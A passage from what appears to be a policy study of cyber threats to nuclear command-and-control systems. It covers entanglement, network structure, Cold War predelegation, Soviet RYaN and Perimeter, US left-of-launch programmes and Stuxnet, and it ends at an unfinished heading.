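Whether China wanted to disable the satellite by cyber attack or only to spy on the relevant systems, it would first have had to break into them. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) notes that the network's operator often cannot tell whether an intruder is collecting intelligence or preparing an attack.

The operator's government might correctly detect preparation for an attack and use force first, even though the attacker was only creating an option it might never have used. Or it might mistake spying for preparation and retaliate against an attack that nobody had planned. Examining the code does not establish whether the intruder plans an attack, since an intruder with access for spying can often install something destructive later. Acton and colleagues add that China seems particularly concerned about cyber operations against dual-use command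 systems.

Intruders can also cause alarm by accident. Code written for a conventional network can spread to a nuclear one connected to it, and a government that finds the code may blame the wrong country. All these mistakes are more likely in a crisis, when each side most wants to know what the other's commanders are planning and is most likely to suspect the worst.

An AI leader that broke into many more of a laggard's networks would give the laggard more opportunities to make this mistake, even if the leader never intended to touch nuclear networks. The laggard's own AI could add to the problem if it became better at finding intruders, because the laggard might then discover years of espionage all at once in the middle of a crisis.

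### Hubs, routes and paths to nuclear use

Acton treats entanglement as a danger in itself. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the danger also depends on the shape of the network. She draws on percolation theory, the study of how networks break down as they lose nodes (the points that links connect). The internet has vast numbers of small nodes and many routes between them, so it can lose many nodes at random and still work. A network with a few large hubs and few routes can collapse after losing one or two hubs.

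Suppose an attacker must disable every node and has an independent, even chance of disabling each one. It would succeed 25 per cent of the time against two hubs, but only about 0.1 per cent of the time against ten small nodes. As with the parallel message routes, a single shared flaw would undo this advantage and raise the chance to 50 per cent. Engineers call this common-mode failure, in which one shared cause disables several supposedly independent systems. Schneider warns that buying large numbers of sensors from one supplier could have this effect.

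She combines the shape of the network with entanglement to predict which kind of nuclear use cyber threats make most likely.

| | Few large hubs with few routes between them | Many small nodes with many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems entangled | Inadvertent nuclear use | Accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear and conventional systems separate | Deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyber attack, but least efficient and most expensive |

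In these scenarios, deliberate nuclear use is mainly the attacker's decision. If a rival's nuclear network is separate from its conventional one and depends on a few hubs, the attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect a large and lasting effect, so it may be tempted to strike first with nuclear weapons. If those hubs also run conventional operations, they become targets in a conventional war. The victim then finds its nuclear forces crippled and may feel pressure to use them, which Acton describes as inadvertent escalation.

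With many small entangled nodes, no single attack does much damage, but the system becomes too complicated for its operators to foresee how a fault will spread. Schneider expects this to lead to accidents, such as a launch caused by a misunderstood order or a failed safety mechanism. Many small, separate nodes would be safest, but a government might not want them for its command posts even if it could afford them, because more posts able to order a launch would weaken negative control, the safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use.

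Real command systems combine several of these structures. American early warning once relied on a few satellites that did little else. It now uses many more sensors, most of them shared with conventional forces, and sends their data to a few processing centres. Disabling one sensor therefore achieves less than it used to, but the processing centres have become tempting targets in both nuclear and conventional war. There are still few command posts, and they have few links. Schneider considers these posts the hardest targets for a cyber attacker to reach and the most dangerous to leave vulnerable.

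The table offers hypotheses without probabilities, and no cyber attack has led to nuclear use, so nobody can check its rankings directly. It does suggest that governments can't judge the risks of entanglement without considering the design of the wider command system. Separating nuclear systems from conventional ones while leaving them dependent on two or three hubs could replace a risk of inadvertent use with a risk of deliberate attack.

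### Corrupted data

Schneider ranks attacks on data that operators trust highest overall because she thinks they are both dangerous and comparatively likely to work, although command posts would be the most damaging targets. An attacker could try to shut down a processing centre by interfering with its power or cooling, but the centre should have generators and manual backups, so the effect would probably be brief. Cutting its communications is difficult and often requires physical access to the links. Falsifying the data also requires access, but Schneider expects this to become easier as attackers learn to inject code by radio.

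False data from a single sensor would probably achieve little, since data from the other sensors would contradict it. Corrupting the centre that combines their reports could do much more harm. If infrared and radar data pass through the same software there, an attacker may be able to falsify both at once.

In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a 2026 interview in Texas National Security Review, Schneider recalls watching a screen for signs of a North Korean attack as a young officer in South Korea. The first time something moved south, a more experienced colleague told her that only a few sensors were working at that hour and that they tended to go wrong in a particular way. She could therefore disregard that part of the picture and trust the rest. With today's many sensors, she says, she would have to believe everything or nothing.

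In her account, a government that fears cyber attack puts its forces on alert and perhaps predelegates authority to fire. Its officers then have little time or room for error, and even a small corruption of their data could lead to a nuclear launch the leadership never chose.

Schneider's ranking of corrupted data depends on operators panicking when they lose trust in their screens, which the evidence does not yet support. She writes in her article that people have so far been overly cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially those with a cyber cause. In the interview, she says deliberate escalation is empirically the most likely path to war, because players in her games tended to hesitate when they were uncertain and grow bolder when they had an exploit. She suggests that AI might make people less cautious by presenting its conclusions too confidently. An officer who would have doubted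 a strange radar signal might believe it after software had assessed it.

### Would a damaged command system lead anyone to fire?

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, think the theory of entanglement rests on the weak assumption that a country about to lose its nuclear weapons will use them first. They call "use it or lose it" a false choice, because the government could also negotiate, surrender, keep fighting with conventional weapons, or move its submarines and mobile missiles to safety. Firing first at a country with a secure second-strike capability would provoke the nuclear attack the government was trying to avoid. If retaliation would be as bad as the attack the government fears, firing first makes sense only when that attack is certain.

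Some argue that entangling nuclear and conventional systems may also prevent war. It creates more nuclear-related targets, which makes a disarming strike harder. A state whose command system is failing may be more inclined to give in. A rival that worries about nuclear escalation may also avoid attacking shared equipment, which could be why China places nuclear and conventional missiles together.

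Their historical evidence covers several wars and crises:

- Soviet fighters fought American nuclear-capable bombers during the Korean War, and Soviet forces shot down some of the bombers that the United States used for reconnaissance, without nuclear escalation.
- The United States and its allies wrecked Iraq's command system in 1991, and Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons.
- India bombed Pakistani forces with nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft in 1999, and both countries used nuclear-capable aircraft against each other in 2019.

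Most of these cases concern aircraft, though. The case most like an attack on NC3 involved a country with no nuclear weapons, and Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that nobody has ever made a blinding attack on the command system of a nuclear-armed state. If fear of escalation has kept countries from attacking shared command systems, as their deterrence argument implies, the absence of nuclear use is weak evidence of what would happen after such an attack.

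Acton's work predates Kroenig and Massa's critique but contains answers to parts of it. Misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window can both affect the United States, even though it has no reason to expect the loss of its nuclear forces. Acton also expects a rival to misread some of the safer alternatives that Kroenig and Massa recommend, such as putting bombers on alert and moving mobile missiles. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that an accident is plausible when forces are on alert and say the risk is worth further study.

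The critics are most persuasive about the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Acton and colleagues explain well why each side would become more alarmed, but say much less about why a leader would then order a nuclear attack that invited retaliation. The critique makes a direct jump from damaged command systems to deliberate nuclear war seem unlikely, but it is weaker against a gradual route through alerts, threats and mistakes.

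Deterrence by entanglement also requires the attacker to understand the danger. Acton and colleagues report that officials and experts in China and Russia do not generally regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. An attacker has little reason to spare a radar that serves nuclear forces if it holds this view or doesn't know the radar has that role.

### The strikes on Russian radars in 2024

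The closest thing to a real test came in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones struck an early-warning radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia. Satellite photographs showed damage to a radar building. A few days later a drone attacked another station near Orsk, much farther from the front.

American and Ukrainian officials disagreed about whether the radar stations had a conventional role, even though their countries were partners. An American official told the *Washington Post* that month that the strikes concerned Washington and that the sites had not supported Russia's war in Ukraine. A Ukrainian official said Russia used the radars to watch Ukrainian drones and missiles.

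Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which fits Kroenig and Massa's argument better than the more alarming versions of entanglement theory. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to expect a nuclear strike from it. Russia also still had its other radars, and the one at Armavir mostly faces south, whereas American land-based missiles would come over the Arctic. Moscow would be much more alarmed if several northern radars failed during a war with the United States.

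### Awareness, agreements and separation

Acton would start with measures a government can take alone. He wants leaders and planners to know that an attack on shared equipment may have a conventional purpose, and that a rival may misread their own attacks in the same way. A senior official, such as the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, could make sure that war plans and purchases reflect these risks. Governments could also build command systems that are less likely to be attacked incidentally and better able to withstand such attacks.

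If relations improved, countries could agree not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, which would help protect the most important warning and communications satellites. Acton also proposes a norm against any cyber interference with command systems, but admits both would be hard to define and carry out. The cyber norm seems especially difficult, because countries would have to give up useful espionage and could not easily check that others had done so.

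Separating nuclear from conventional systems looks like a more direct remedy. China may not want to, since mixing them helps protect its conventional missiles, and Russia may find it too expensive. The United States has decided to separate its communications satellites. One new set will serve nuclear forces, with an initial capability expected in 2031, and another will give conventional forces a data rate nearly 20 times greater. According to *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space*, this change came largely from reforms to how the Pentagon buys equipment, and leaders may never have chosen it for strategic reasons. Separation still has strategic effects, because attacking a purely conventional satellite carries less risk of nuclear escalation and is therefore more tempting.

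Whether a satellite is shared also affects what the victim can infer from an attack on it. Suppose American analysts think there is a 2 per cent chance that an enemy is planning a nuclear strike. They expect the enemy to attack a communications satellite 90 per cent of the time before such a strike, and 30 per cent of the time in a purely conventional war if the satellite is shared. An attack on a shared satellite should raise their estimate to only about 6 per cent. If the satellite serves nuclear forces alone, a conventional attacker might hit it 1 per cent of the time, by mistake, and an attack should raise the estimate to about 65 per cent. Separation would make misleading attacks much rarer, but each one would give the victim much stronger reason to expect a nuclear strike. The United States would therefore need to tell its rivals which satellites serve nuclear forces, and convince them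 that it is telling the truth.

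## Cold War plans to attack command, and the responses to them

During the Cold War, both superpowers feared that a nuclear attack would begin with a strike on the leaders and headquarters able to order retaliation. Strategists call this decapitation. Both governments expected bombers, missiles and jammers rather than malicious code, but they faced the same problem that a state behind in AI would face today, which is how to retaliate if its leaders cannot give the order. The American solution is partly documented in orders that the US government began to declassify in the 1990s. The Soviet evidence is thinner and comes mainly from East German spy files, interviews and the memories of retired officers.

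### Eisenhower's instructions

In March 1956, President Dwight Eisenhower asked the State and Defense Departments for a policy on authorising nuclear use in advance. He wanted commanders to be able to respond quickly if a Soviet attack on Washington killed him and everyone else entitled to give the order, according to *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), by the National Security Archive, a research group. In late 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against approaching bombers. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and, in late 1959, instructions to individual commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range nuclear forces, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic.

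President Kennedy left the instructions in place, and President Johnson renewed them in March 1964 with few changes. That September, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarised them for him. His summary and the other papers that the National Security Archive obtained show that the commanders' freedom to fire depended on the target.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do without the president |
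|---|---|
| Bombers approaching the United States, or submarines about to fire missiles at it | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or at sea, without consulting anyone |
| Major attack on US forces abroad | Try to reach the president. If that failed, or if waiting meant catastrophic defeat, use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces but not against Soviet territory |
| Nuclear attack on the United States | Try to reach the president. If that failed, the head of Strategic Air Command could order an attack on Soviet territory |

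Eisenhower edited the drafts himself, according to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). He thought giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted the Pentagon's second-in-command to meet the chosen officers and make sure they all understood the text the same way. The officers' authority lasted only until they could communicate with the president or his successor again.

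He also insisted that a commander must know for certain that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had taken place before retaliating. Cutting the links between Washington and Strategic Air Command would therefore have met only one of the two conditions for a strike on the Soviet Union.

The rule for forces abroad was looser. Burr points out that it did not distinguish clearly between nuclear and conventional attacks, so a general in Europe whose troops were being overrun by Soviet tanks could have used nuclear weapons first. Soviet jamming of his links to Washington, even for ordinary military reasons, would have made that more likely. Acton describes this kind of inadvertent escalation, and an American president's orders had effectively allowed for it.

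The order to Strategic Air Command is still partly censored in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. One sentence begins with a confirmed nuclear attack and a failure to reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the deleted remainder presumably told the commander what he could then do. The equivalent order in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* requires the commander to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. That safeguard gave him a few hours to correct a mistake, but it could not work for ballistic missiles, which cannot be recalled.

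Officials knew the arrangement was dangerous. Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate facing a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president. Two years later, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide, yet in 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions.

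Eisenhower planned to show the instructions to only six or seven top commanders. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, feared that allies who heard of them would try to restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel US forces. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed, and he did not correct this when Bundy advised him to make a statement. Concern about allies and voters thus explained much of the secrecy, but the secrecy also meant that a Soviet planner might have thought destroying Washington would prevent retaliation.

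The National Security Archive's 1998 account of presidential decisions stops in March 1964 because later arrangements were still classified. It cites research by Bruce Blair, a Brookings Institution analyst, indicating that predelegation continued until at least the late 1980s.

### Soviet fear of decapitation

By the early 1980s, Soviet leaders also had reason to worry about attacks on their headquarters. The United States was preparing to put Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in West Germany from November 1983. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of translated East German intelligence files with commentary, explains that the Pershing's short flight time threatened Soviet nuclear command. Soviet command was also highly centralised. Even today, one bunker 30 metres underground near Moscow keeps in contact with every combat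 post of Russia's strategic missile forces, where almost 6,000 officers are on duty, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*.

Sergei Tarasenko, a former Soviet foreign ministry official, recalled in 1993 that a superior had shown him a top-secret KGB paper in about late 1983. According to his remarks, reproduced on the website Dedefensa, the KGB believed that the United States had prepared everything for a first strike and could disable the whole Soviet system by hitting its command centres.

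In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB before becoming Soviet leader in 1982, privately told Erich Mielke, the East German minister of state security, that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one. He said they wanted enough military superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting, and added, "Maybe I am wrong." The situation he described is close to Gartzke and Lindsay's case of a state that knows its rival has the advantage and expects to lose every crisis. By 1983 Andropov was telling his allies that it was hard to say where extortion ended and preparation for war began.

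In 1981 the KGB set up Operation RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to detect preparations for a surprise strike. The KGB created 300 posts for the operation. Its officers eventually had a list of 292 signs to watch for, including activity in the White House parking lot, and in 1986 the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of them to some extent.

A list that long is bound to produce false alarms. If each sign had, say, a 2 per cent chance of changing for innocent reasons in any month, about six would change in an ordinary month. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no indication that the KGB or the East Germans had ranked the signs or decided how many would amount to a warning. The KGB also required its officers abroad to report alarming information even when they doubted it. These reports alarmed headquarters, which asked for more.

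The CIA (1997) judged that Soviet fears were probably genuine, and that Moscow was reacting partly to American-led naval and air operations near its borders. The forces used concealment and deception to get past Soviet early warning. These operations are better documented than most attempts to blind or mislead a nuclear rival. They were meant partly as psychological pressure, and they seem to have alarmed Soviet leaders more than intended.

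Accounts differ on how close the Soviet Union came to acting on this fear. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo in May 1983 that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, later dismissed RYaN as "window dressing". Fischer writes that the stark tone of the KGB's cables had mesmerised him and other commentators, and that the East German files allow a more balanced view. He still concludes that Soviet and East German leaders were sincerely afraid.

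### Canopy Wing

East German intelligence also learned of Canopy Wing, the alleged American programme to disrupt Soviet command. If real, the programme would have justified some of this fear. Gartzke and Lindsay report that an East German officer obtained classified documents about it, allegedly from a NATO source.

Most of the methods on the East German list were meant to cut communications links. The Americans would block communications electronically immediately before striking, so that the Soviet Union could not respond. They would short-circuit communications and weapons with microscopic carbon fibres, and use the transmitters of Radio Free Europe and Voice of America, which normally broadcast news to the Soviet bloc, to cause interference. Precision weapons would destroy command bunkers. The list also included a plan to imitate Soviet commanders with computer-generated voices and send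 false orders to aircraft and submarines.

Imitating a voice was an ambitious goal in the early 1980s. Cheap software can now do it, though a forged order would still need valid authentication codes.

Warsaw Pact officials who learned of Canopy Wing said it sent "ice-cold shivers down our spines", as Lindsay quotes them. The Soviet response is much less clear. According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017), the Americans had kept quiet about the programme because the Soviets could probably fix the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily. The paper adds that the Soviets "may have" done so for their strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s, but it does not describe the repair.

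All these accounts depend on East German intelligence sources, and most of the files of East Germany's foreign intelligence service did not survive until German unification. Gartzke and Lindsay call the details sketchy. But East German spies did obtain genuine American plans, including a 1981 war plan of the US Army's V Corps described in the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*. Gartzke and Lindsay also think that Canopy Wing resembles other American programmes of the time for attacking Soviet nuclear forces.

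Something like Canopy Wing probably existed, but it is unclear whether it would have worked. According to the document, its sponsors wanted to make a counterattack "impossible", but there is no record in the public sources of a test against Soviet equipment. The list also combines jamming with bombing, which suggests that the planners did not expect jamming to be enough.

Green and Long describe a better-documented case of a secret advantage that the United States lost. In the 1960s, the US Navy became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. American leaders kept this secret because the Soviets could have responded by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring revealed it to the Soviets, who developed countermeasures, and the United States took years to recover part of the capability. The capability was used to find weapons rather than to cut off their commanders' communications,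 but the United States faced the same problem that was later called the cyber commitment problem.

In both cases, the weaker side learned of its vulnerability from human spies, without having to match American technology. An AI leader would run the same risk of exposure through spies, because some of its own people would have to know which of a rival's systems it had entered.

### Perimeter

The best-known Soviet protection against decapitation is Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in English. The version that the Soviet Union put into service probably would not have launched the Soviet arsenal by itself, contrary to popular accounts.

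The main witness is Valery Yarynich, an officer in the first Soviet division of intercontinental missiles who became an expert on nuclear command. In the early 1980s he visited Perimeter's deeply buried, spherical concrete bunkers. According to a piece about him in West Hawaii Today (2012), a handful of duty officers there might have had to decide whether to launch a retaliatory strike.

In the usual Western reconstruction, which draws on the recollections of Yarynich and other Soviet veterans, the officers could act only if the leadership or General Staff had activated the system, presumably during a crisis, the bunker had lost contact with them, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The officers could then launch a few command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to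 the surviving missiles.

Machines did the sensing and transmitted the launch order, with officers acting between those two steps. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. How much freedom the officers had is less clear. They might have refused to launch, but they were trained to follow a checklist and might have treated the three conditions as an order, in which case their presence would have mattered less than it seems.

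Perimeter was therefore partly a form of predelegation. Eisenhower gave his authority to a few of the most senior officers, whereas Perimeter would have left the decision to whoever was on duty. But both arrangements required evidence of nuclear explosions as well as loss of contact with the capital before anyone struck the enemy's homeland. If the veterans' account is accurate, a power cut or a jammed link could not have set off Perimeter on its own. To trigger it by deception, an attacker would also have had to fake evidence of the explosions while the leadership had the system switched on.

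Perimeter would have complicated an attack that relied on a plan like Canopy Wing. Blocking Moscow's orders would have helped the attacker only until the first warheads landed, because their explosions would have met the last of Perimeter's three conditions. The attacker would then have had to jam the command rockets' signal as well, or destroy nearly all the missiles set to receive it.

The system could not protect those missiles. Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general, made this point in an interview with the Russian weekly *Zvezda*, which the blog Russian Defense Policy reports. He said that Perimeter was functioning and had been improved, but that by the time it came into use Russia could launch "only the missiles which survive" the first strike. His statement is the main public evidence that Perimeter still works, but a Russian general has good reason to say so whether or not it is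 true. If the improvements included new digital equipment, they could have made Perimeter more reliable but also given an intruder a way in that the old system didn't have.

Yarynich came to think that keeping Perimeter secret was "utter stupidity", because such a system deters only an adversary that knows about it. The Soviet Union had made the same choice of secrecy as the United States under Eisenhower and Johnson.

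### What the weaker side did

The Soviet Union is the nearest historical equivalent to a state that is behind in technology and fears for its nuclear command. The Wilson Center's account suggests that Soviet leaders eventually realised they could not catch up with the West. The Soviet Union did not strike first, even in 1983, when its fear was near its height.

It may have planned to, though, if it became convinced that an attack was coming. Surikov, a Soviet missile specialist, told an American interviewer that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption. According to interview notes held by the National Security Archive, he said that the best-informed military and civilian leaders did not believe their forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively. They distrusted the communications and launch controls as well as the missiles. In its RYaN cables, the KGB wrote of giving Soviet forces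 time for "retaliatory measures", but Fischer thinks the logic of the alert points to striking first.

Surikov's account is evidence that a state aware of its weakness will not necessarily become more cautious. But it is one man's recollection, and Perimeter is evidence against the simplest reading of it, that the Soviet Union relied entirely on firing first. A government that did so would have had little reason to build a system for firing after its leaders were dead. Perimeter may even have made pre-emption less tempting, since a leader who trusted it could wait for better information.

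The other Soviet responses were less dramatic. The Soviet Union probably repaired the weaknesses it knew about, although in the case of Canopy Wing the evidence is only that it "may have" done so. It partly automated and partly delegated retaliation. It also put a great deal of effort into watching for an attack, a response missing from the usual list of striking, hardening, delegating and automating. RYaN was probably the most dangerous of these measures in peacetime, because it could produce a false warning even if the enemy did nothing to cause one. Soviet and East German intelligence officials recognised this danger. In 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, spoke of the need to avoid being deceived by the indicators, and his East German counterpart Markus Wolf asked for constant checks on whether a crisis was real.

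Negotiation was another possible response. Schaefer thinks it plausible that Soviet anxieties, heightened by RYaN, contributed to Mikhail Gorbachev's later turn towards disarmament. Gorbachev had many other reasons, so fear of decapitation can explain only a small part of the turn.

A state can fear an attack on its command without being technologically behind. The United States was not behind the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but it delegated authority because an attack could have killed the president before he gave an order. In the 1980s it also spent billions of dollars on better warning and command systems for fear of a Soviet surprise attack. On the Soviet side, Perimeter's bunkers already existed in the early 1980s, when the United States was allegedly developing Canopy Wing, so Perimeter was more likely a response to the general danger than to that programme.

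The Cold War offers only one rivalry to learn from, and neither side ever carried out the attack that the other feared. The systems were also mostly analogue, so nobody had to search millions of lines of code for a flaw that might not exist. An attacker in 1983 needed transmitters, aircraft and carbon fibres, and a defender could respond by changing a radio procedure or adding another communications link.

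RYaN also moved slowly. It began in 1981, but the East Germans did not start their part in earnest until 1985 and then took more than a year to organise a situation centre. A government that feared an AI-equipped rival could find new flaws every week would not want to wait that long. New radios, bunkers and command rockets take years to build. A leader can delegate authority more quickly with a signed letter, although Eisenhower, who faced no such deadline, spent more than three years settling the wording.

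## Reported operations and programmes to stop missiles before launch

If Canopy Wing was real, the United States never announced it. American officials now say openly that they want to stop enemy missiles before launch, or "left of launch", but they rarely say how. Most accounts of operations come from journalists, security companies or the victims, and some conflict.

### What the Pentagon has said

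In a 2014 memo to the secretary of defense, the heads of the US Navy and Army called spending on missile defence "unsustainable" and asked for cheaper methods, including left-of-launch ones, which stop missiles before they are fired, according to The Washington Times (2025).

In April 2016, Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon policy official, told senators that efforts to deal with missiles before launch were under way (McKeon 2016, *Statement of Brian P. McKeon*). He said these efforts would give leaders more options and leave fewer missiles for interceptors to hit, but he did not name any method. The next day, Rogers opened what he described as a new kind of hearing, because it covered programmes for stopping missiles before and after launch together (Rogers 2016, *Hearing of the Strategic Forces Subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee*).

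The Department of Defense's 2019 *Missile Defense Review* made attacks on missiles before launch part of missile defence strategy. It said that in a conflict "with a rogue state or within a region", American forces would "degrade, disrupt, or destroy" missiles before launch. Its examples of what this would require were better intelligence, surveillance and long-range weapons for hitting mobile launchers. Its discussion of these attacks does not mention cyber operations.

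The 2022 review used the broader term "missile defeat". The Department of Defense's *Missile Defense Review (MDR) Factsheet* defines this as activity across the whole government to counter the development, acquisition, spread and use of enemy missiles, and applies the term to North Korea. The review called for combining "kinetic" and "non-kinetic" means, in a passage quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon’s missile defense review lacks execution plan, analysts say* (2022). Non-kinetic means, such as cyber attack and jamming, work without physically striking the target. The review continued to rely on deterrence against Russian and Chinese intercontinental missiles.

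President Trump's executive order of January 2025, *The Iron Dome for America*, started the programme now called Golden Dome, a planned missile shield for the whole United States. The order requires plans for defeating missile attacks "prior to launch" and for non-kinetic capabilities to supplement interceptors. Unlike the 2019 review, it does not limit the pre-launch work to rogue states or regional wars, and it names "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries" as the source of the threat. It also promises to guarantee America's own second-strike capability, and Russian and Chinese planners could reasonably wonder what the order implies for theirs.

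Officials have since said little about this part of the plan. When a reporter asked General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, how left of launch would fit into it, he answered, "Can't talk about it." *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein* (Guetlein, 2026) does not mention a pre-launch element. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said in September 2025 that he wanted to engage missiles earlier in flight "and eventually left of launch".

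The task force preparing Golden Dome for operation recently added cyber defence of the shield to its duties. Its deputy commander said this work does not include offensive operations, according to ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*. The first stage of the shield, due by 2028, is supposed to defend against what Guetlein called "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*.

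### What Congress has paid for

According to the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the Pentagon requested $20.3 billion for missile defence and defeat in 2021, including $3.2 billion for stopping missiles before launch ("left-of-launch" activities). For 2022 it requested $20.4 billion, including $3.8 billion for left-of-launch activities. The left-of-launch sums cover everything from bombing to hacking, and CSIS's *Seeking Alignment* identifies hypersonic strike missiles as a major area of growth. According to the 2019 review, more than $700 million of extra funding in 2017 and 2018 went on finding and destroying mobile missiles, mainly North Korea's. None of these figures shows how much the Pentagon spends on cyber attack.

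Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, has made spending on stopping missiles before launch harder to follow. At a briefing on the 2026 budget, the Pentagon included "left of launch defeat initiatives" in the $25 billion requested for the shield but gave no separate figure for them. Congress provided $24.4 billion through a special budget law in 2025. The Aerospace Corporation (2025), a research centre funded by the US government, counted $9.2 billion of this as funding for space-based tracking of threats before and after launch. Such tracking helps with both bombing launchers and intercepting missiles in flight.

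Some legislators who oversee Golden Dome know little more about it than the public does. Senator Angus King, the senior opposition member of the Senate's missile defence panel, said in December 2025 that he had not yet heard the plan's most basic elements, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome’s attributes*. The programme's total funding is also unsettled. *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators cut the administration's latest request, which was for $17 billion, in a draft bill in November 2026.

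Some of what officials call "left of launch" involves no attack. Speakers at a space industry conference in April 2026 mostly talked about intelligence and early warning (Werner 2026, *Countering missile threats ‘left of launch’*). The head of the agency building the tracking satellites said "our job really starts at launch", though a contractor predicted that cyber would be the key area of conflict before launch. The United States funds ways to stop missiles before launch and wants some of them to be non-kinetic, but no public document shows that it has a working exploit against another country's nuclear missiles.

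### The case for acting early

Advocates of left of launch begin with the shortage of interceptors. The United States has 44 to protect its territory from intercontinental missiles, and even a moderate attack would overwhelm them, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. American intelligence expects North Korea to have 50 intercontinental missiles by 2035, a projection cited in the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*. Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome, a much bigger shield, at about $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion for a system that still could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Guetlein calls it "economically untenable" in the long term to rely on a few multimillion-dollar interceptors against many cheaper missiles. McKeon said the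 Pentagon could never buy enough interceptors for regional wars.

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how much a pre-launch attack might help. Suppose North Korea tries to launch 20 missiles at the United States, the defenders fire four interceptors at each one they engage, and each interceptor independently has a 50% chance of hitting. The 44 interceptors can engage only 11 of the missiles, so about ten of the 20 get through on average. If sabotage stops half of the missiles before launch, the defenders can engage all of the rest. On average fewer than one then gets through, although there is still an almost 50% chance that at least one does.

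Sabotage could also be much cheaper than interception, because a flaw in one component might disable every missile that contains it. CSIS's *The 2022 Missile Defense Review* predicts that left-of-launch measures will help determine how many interceptors the United States needs against North Korea. Buying fewer interceptors on that basis would be risky, though, because a software update might remove the flaw, and more interceptors would take years to build.

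Advocates also want leaders to have more choices in a crisis. Without left-of-launch tools, a president who sees a missile being prepared can either wait and rely on interceptors or bomb the launcher. A cyber attack might stop the missile without killing anyone. It might also need less help from allies, whose bases and airspace matter for many other pre-launch options, as a speaker noted in CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In*.

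In June 2019 Trump called off a planned strike on Iran, which had shot down an American drone. It then emerged that the United States had carried out cyber attacks on Iranian weapons systems to prevent missile launches, according to *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (Lewis and Unal, 2019), a Chatham House commentary. Advocates have a similar use in mind, but it is unclear whether these attacks prevented any launches. Iran didn't fire missiles at American forces in the days that followed, but it may never have intended to. In January 2020 it fired more than a dozen at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, so any damage from the cyber attacks either hadn't lasted or hadn't affected those missiles.

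### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-documented act of cyber sabotage against a nuclear programme, targeted uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran, rather than missiles. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators normal readings, so the machines wore out or broke for no obvious reason. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010.

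Symantec, a security company that analysed the code, found signs that development had begun by late 2005, so the attackers needed about four years to cause this damage, although they may have caused some earlier. The plant's computers at Natanz were isolated from outside networks, so the attackers needed people or equipment to carry the code inside. The code could spread on USB sticks, and Symantec traced the later versions to infections at five organisations in Iran, apparently chosen for their links to the plant. Dutch and American journalists reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped to get an early version inside.

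Stuxnet shows that an air gap can fail even at a secret, heavily guarded plant. It also supports the earlier point that code behind an air gap has to work largely by itself. Stuxnet spread from machine to machine to reach its target and infected tens of thousands of computers around the world. A Belarusian security company found it in June 2010.

The damage was limited. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The attackers could still count this as a success, because they wanted to delay the programme and could do so gradually. An attacker trying to block retaliation couldn't accept the same result, since disabling one missile in nine would leave the other eight ready to fire.

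### North Korea's failed tests

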